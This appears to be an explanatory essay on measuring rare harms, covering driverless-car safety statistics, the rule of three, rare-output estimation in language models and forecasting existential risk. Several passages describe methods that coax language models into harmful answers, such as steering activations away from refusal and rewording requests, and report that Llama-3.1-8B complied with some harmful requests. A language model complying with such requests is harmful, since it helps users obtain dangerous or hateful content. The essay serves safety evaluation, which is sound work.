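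### Independent measurements and expert agreement

A separate measurement can supply the missing labels if it covers cases regardless of what the system decided. *Getting It Right* describes a trial with nearly 19,000 men that offered everyone a prostate biopsy at the end, whatever their earlier tests showed. In the placebo group, more than half of the men found to have cancer had normal tests throughout. Ordinary practice would have found few of those cancers, because doctors wouldn't have biopsied men with normal tests.

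A roadside camera could do this for a car by recording pedestrians whether or not the car's software noticed them. The camera would have to fail on different cases from the software, and it could still only show that a pedestrian was there, not that the car would have hit them without braking. Engineers should also use the same measurement for every case. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns that using a better reference test for positive results than for negative ones makes a diagnostic test look more accurate than it is. Engineers would make that mistake if they sent people to check every alarm but relied on the car's own later judgment to confirm every all-clear.

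Where no measurement exists, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest using expert agreement. They studied calls to a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The county learns whether a child was later placed outside the home only if staff investigated the report. The researchers trained a model to predict the staff's decisions. When it gave a report less than a 5% chance of investigation, they took this as a sign that staff would consistently dismiss such reports, and labelled the report "no placement". This provides labels for cases that weighting can't handle.

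On the real data, the added labels made little difference because staff confidently dismissed only a few reports. The labels helped much more in a version with partly artificial labels, but the researchers had built that version so that the experts' confident dismissals were always right. The method takes almost no extra work, but it depends entirely on confident dismissals being right. If the staff all wrongly dismiss the same kind of report, the model learns their mistake.

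## What can be learned when the dangerous outcome almost never happens?

Even if every judgment gets a label, a clean record is weak evidence about a rare harm. Suppose a robot crosses 1,000 patches of gravel without tipping over. We would expect this if the risk of tipping were one in a million per patch, but a risk of one in 1,000 would still produce a clean record 37% of the time.

### The rule of three

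If each trial has a chance *p* of going wrong, the chance of *n* clean trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. Ruling out a risk of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials, and one in a million takes about three million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so if a robot tips over once, ruling out a risk of one in 1,000 takes about 4,700 trials.

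The trials must be independent and alike, and the resolver must almost never raise a false alarm, because when the risk is this small, false alarms would outnumber real events. The bound is also only an upper limit, so after 3,000 crossings without incident, the true risk could be one in 10,000 or one in a billion.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, applied this arithmetic to driverless cars. In 2013, Americans drove nearly 3 trillion miles and 32,719 people died on the roads, or about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher. If there were one death, it would need about 435 million miles. Estimating the rate to within 20% would take about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

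By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five US metropolitan areas, almost exactly the first of these distances. The company compares its crashes with an estimate for human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published differences and percentages, and include crashes that were someone else's fault.

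| Outcome of crash | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |

The mileage is ample for these three outcomes. With only three serious crashes, their rate is uncertain, but even its 95% upper bound is only about 13% of the human benchmark. The benchmark comes from police reports and isn't adjusted for the time of day, and Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' objection that the cars drive only on pre-mapped urban roads. These weaknesses don't seem enough to explain a nearly twentyfold difference on the roads where Waymo operates, but the result doesn't extend to snow or country lanes.

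Deaths are the only outcome still unsettled. Waymo doesn't report them separately because it hasn't driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison. At the 2013 national rate, we would expect about three deaths over this distance, so even zero deaths would barely be convincing evidence of a lower rate.

Splitting the data into smaller groups, such as cities, also quickly leaves little evidence about each one. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes over the 8.6 million miles that Waymo drove. Waymo had none, which its page lists as a 100% reduction, but a fleet only as safe as human drivers would also have had none about 15% of the time.

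### Calibrated at 10%, wrong at one in a million

A system can have a low average calibration error and still be badly wrong about small risks. Suppose it correctly estimates a 10% risk for 10,000 situations, but estimates a one-in-a-million risk for another million situations where the true risk is one in 10,000. About 100 of the million end badly, when the system predicted one. Yet its expected calibration error is only 0.0001, and its Brier score is only 0.001% worse than it would be with perfect estimates.

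The logarithmic score is more sensitive to this error, as it usually is to underestimates, and worsens by about 8%. But it worsens only because the record contains those 100 bad endings. If the record held 1,000 of the low-risk situations instead of a million, there would be a 90% chance that none ended badly, and in that case the wrong estimate would score slightly better than the right one.

Engineers can't reliably correct a system's estimates for very rare outcomes using data from common ones. A correction curve fitted to predictions between 5% and 50% has no data near one in a million, so an engineer who extends it that far is guessing at its shape. Researchers have several ways to work around the missing data, but each relies on an assumption.

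### Near misses and milder crashes

Engineers can count milder, more common events. In the 2013 figures there were about 70 injuries for every death, so a fleet could show that it matches the human injury rate by driving about 4 million miles without an injury. If the same ratio holds for the fleet, dividing its injury count by 70 estimates its deaths. Near misses, such as passing within half a metre of a pedestrian, are more common still, and a car can record them itself.

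This works only if the same share of mild events turns severe in the new system as in the old one. Waymo's figures suggest the share can change a lot. In the human benchmark, about one injury crash in 18 is serious. At that rate, about ten of Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have been serious, but only three were. A gap that large would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

One likely reason is that Waymo's cars have a different mix of crashes. Nearly half of their injury crashes are front-to-rear collisions, compared with about a sixth for human drivers. In the human benchmark, there are 34 airbag crashes for every 100 injury crashes among front-to-rear collisions, and 60 for every 100 among intersection crashes. Waymo has cut injury crashes at intersections by 96%, so its remaining crashes are probably milder.

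In this case the human ratio exaggerates the danger, but it could also hide it. Suppose engineers make a car keep further away from every pedestrian it detects. Near misses might fall by 90% while deaths hardly change, if most deaths happen when the car doesn't detect the pedestrian at all. The car's own count would also leave out near misses with people it didn't detect. (Some near misses are also harms that braking averted, and a car that brakes well may record plenty of them.)

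Engineers can at least test whether near misses predict minor injuries, because both are common enough to count. If the prediction doesn't hold across different roads and software versions, there is little reason to trust near misses as a guide to deaths.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases seen

A developer can study how much more extreme the worst cases become as the sample grows, instead of counting milder events. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this for language models, which may answer billions of queries after being tested on a few thousand. For each test query, they measured the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows a particular unwanted behaviour. A query can have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 even if no sampled answer has shown the behaviour, so the method can be used before any failure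 is observed.

The researchers convert each probability *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and take the ten highest scores. They fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare such queries are, and extend it to rarer queries. Along this line, the exponent of the worst probability shrinks by a constant factor whenever the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a probability of about 10⁻⁶, and the worst of 1,000 about 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If it keeps shrinking by a third, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst of 100,000 about 1.7%.

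Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, gives some reason to expect such a line, but only far enough out in the tail and for certain distributions. Jones and colleagues tested it on Claude models with requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method, fitting a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time.

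The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Since most forecasts were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of thousands on average. These were probabilities of one exact sentence, which are tiny and hard to forecast. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of attempts.

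The line is useful only if the tail keeps its shape. Ten queries out of 1,000 give no information about a kind of query that appears once in 100,000 and works for a different reason, such as queries in a rare language that the model's safety training didn't cover. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test queries and real ones come from the same source, which is false when users adapt their attacks to the model. They extrapolated by at most three orders of magnitude, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones would take six.

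### Making the rare event common

A simulator or a language model can run as often as its developers can afford, and they can change it so that it fails more often. In importance sampling, they draw samples from the changed version and give each one the weight

probability under the original ÷ probability under the changed version.

Suppose a failure has a probability of one in a million, and the changed version fails one time in ten. A thousand samples from the changed version then contain about 100 failures. If each failure is 100,000 times as likely under the changed version, each counts as 1/100,000 of a failure, and the estimate is one in a million, give or take about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million samples to be as precise.

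The estimate is right on average, but a single estimate can be far too low if the changed version rarely fails in some of the ways the original does. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose 99% of real failures follow a route that the changed version almost never takes. Nearly every estimate would then be 100 times too low, and occasionally a single sample with an enormous weight would make one far too high. An engineer who ran the method once would probably get a number that looked steady and precise but was far too low.

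In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested such methods on small language models, where they could find the right answer by brute force. Each method estimated how often a given token, or word fragment, would be the model's top prediction after a random string of tokens. To get the reference answers, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings. They chose tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and allowed each method only about 65,000 runs.

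Importance sampling, which searches for strings that trigger the token, did best. Wu and Hilton also tried a method that doesn't need to find a trigger. It splits the model's internal state into two parts and combines every first part with every second part, which turns 65,000 real states into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This is valid only if the two parts are independent. The method did worse than importance sampling but better than ordinary sampling.

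Squared error can't compare methods at this scale, because zero and one in 100 million are both within 0.00000001 of one in a billion. Wu and Hilton therefore used a proper score that depends only on the ratio *r* of the true probability to the estimate:

*r* − ln *r* − 1.

The penalty is about 94 for an estimate that is 100 times too low and 3.6 for one that is 100 times too high. An estimate of zero gets an infinite penalty, so each method's estimates were first adjusted with a formula fitted to the known answers, which nobody would have in practice.

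*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) removed the need for that adjustment by using a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero. On the same test, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the method with artificial states tended to overestimate. The paper added a method that approaches the event in stages. If one in ten states at each stage reaches the next, six stages give a probability of one in a million, but the program never has to find anything rarer than one in ten.

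The staged method generally did better when overestimates and underestimates were about equally bad, and the artificial states did better when underestimates were much worse. Parulekar and Liu suggest that auditors of catastrophic risks may reasonably prefer a method that tends to overestimate. Such a method isn't calibrated, and someone who knows its bias should correct for it before comparing the risk with others. Even the reference answers are imprecise at the lowest probabilities, where 4.3 billion runs produce the outcome only about four times.

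Making failures common in larger models requires a different method. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five models with up to about 14 billion parameters on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave its single most likely answer, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each. To estimate these small probabilities, they made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activations away from refusal, then weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it relative to the unsafe version. The estimates generally matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

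That comparison excludes requests for which 10,000 ordinary samples contained no harmful answer, so it provides no check on estimates far below one in 10,000. One such estimate, 5 × 10⁻¹², depends entirely on the weights. The resolver was another language model, which makes mistakes of its own.

Even an exact risk estimate for one request would be a poor guide to the risk when users phrase it differently. Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of complying with one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in eight million, but it was 28% for a reworded version with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues therefore estimated the risk for 25 rewordings of each request and used 30% of the results to predict the worst cases among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both groups, so this was an easier test than predicting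 the risk from new requests.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method that avoids building an unsafe version of the model. It samples only from the original model, but repeatedly shifts effort towards partial answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. This removes the risk of choosing a bad substitute model. The method still depends on recognising these partial answers early, so a failure that looks harmless until its last sentence would be hard to find.

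For cars, the equivalent is a simulator. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. This is useful evidence about deaths, which driverless cars haven't yet driven enough miles to provide. But the sample contains only crashes that people had, so it can't include a death that a driverless car might cause in a way no human driver would.

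### Pooling a fleet

A single car would need thousands of years to drive 275 million miles, so companies add up the miles driven by a whole fleet. The total is meaningful if the cars run similar software in similar conditions. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases. It points out that recent miles make up most of the total, and that researchers have long pooled data this way for features such as automatic emergency braking.

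That is reasonable for judging the service to date, but less so for judging the next release. The fleet drove roughly 50 million miles in three months, going from about 220 million in March 2026 to 271 million in June. At that pace, a new release would need about 16 months to collect 275 million miles of its own, and the company will have replaced it long before then. Engineers therefore have to assume that the old record still applies, even though a software change that prevents 1,000 minor crashes could also introduce a new way to kill someone.

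Pooling can also hide a dangerous condition. If 1% of the fleet's miles were in thick fog, that would be 2.7 million miles. A record with no deaths in those miles would rule out only a death rate above 1.1 per million miles, about 100 times the average human rate.

Cars that run the same software share its mistakes. If the software handles a rare pattern of roadworks wrongly, every car that drives past that day may make the same mistake. Their miles on that street then count as little more than one trial.

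### Events that can happen only once

None of these methods gives a frequency for an event that can happen only once, such as human extinction. If a forecaster gives extinction by 2100 a 1% chance, we have no group of similar centuries in which to count extinctions. A forecast of 0% would also always get the best score, because nobody would be left to score the forecasts if extinction happened.

Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) cite Mill and Keynes among those who deny that unique events have probabilities. They also present the opposing view that every event is unique in some way, so its probability depends on which events it is grouped with. Calibration groups events by the probability the forecaster gave them. If a forecaster's past estimates of 5% were calibrated, that is some reason to take their 5% seriously on a question that will never resolve.

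This reason is weaker for smaller probabilities and more distant events. By the rule of three, showing that a forecaster's "less than 0.1%" is justified would take 3,000 resolved questions with no events, and few people have answered that many. Forecasters also have feedback and recent precedents for short-term questions, which they lack for questions about the end of the century.

A 2022 tournament with 169 subject experts and superforecasters tested whether skill on short-term questions is linked to any particular view of long-term risk. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, especially about AI, and that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*,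 38 of the 172 questions have now resolved. The two groups were about equally accurate on them, and accuracy had almost no correlation with a participant's estimates of long-term risk.

The short-term record gives no reason to prefer either the high or the low estimates. But 38 questions, several of them about the same trend, are too few to show that the two are equally good. Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued. A rule that never predicts a catastrophe will do well on such questions until a catastrophe happens.

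Longer records are rare. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* points out that a proper experiment would take at least ten years, and that many old forecasts are too vague to score. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 for 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to borders. As forecasts covered longer periods, accuracy also fell faster on subjects where specialists had no advantage even in the short run. Short-term questions may therefore help identify the subjects on which long-term forecasts deserve some trust.

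Tetlock and colleagues also recalculated the scores as if history had gone differently. The specialists' advantage would have been larger if Iran had built a nuclear weapon before 2022, and would have disappeared if there had been a nuclear war. Even after 25 years, then, the ranking of forecasters depended on whether one or two rare events occurred.

Resolved questions can sometimes test a step in the reasoning behind a risk estimate. Participants in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts an 8.6% chance, that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did. Suppose a forecaster had put the chance of very powerful AI by 2040 at 10%, and the chance that such AI would cause a catastrophe at 5%, for a total of 0.5%. After seeing faster progress, the forecaster might raise the first number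 to 40%, which would raise the total to 2%. But the 5% would still be untested, and checking the two numbers for consistency wouldn't test it either.
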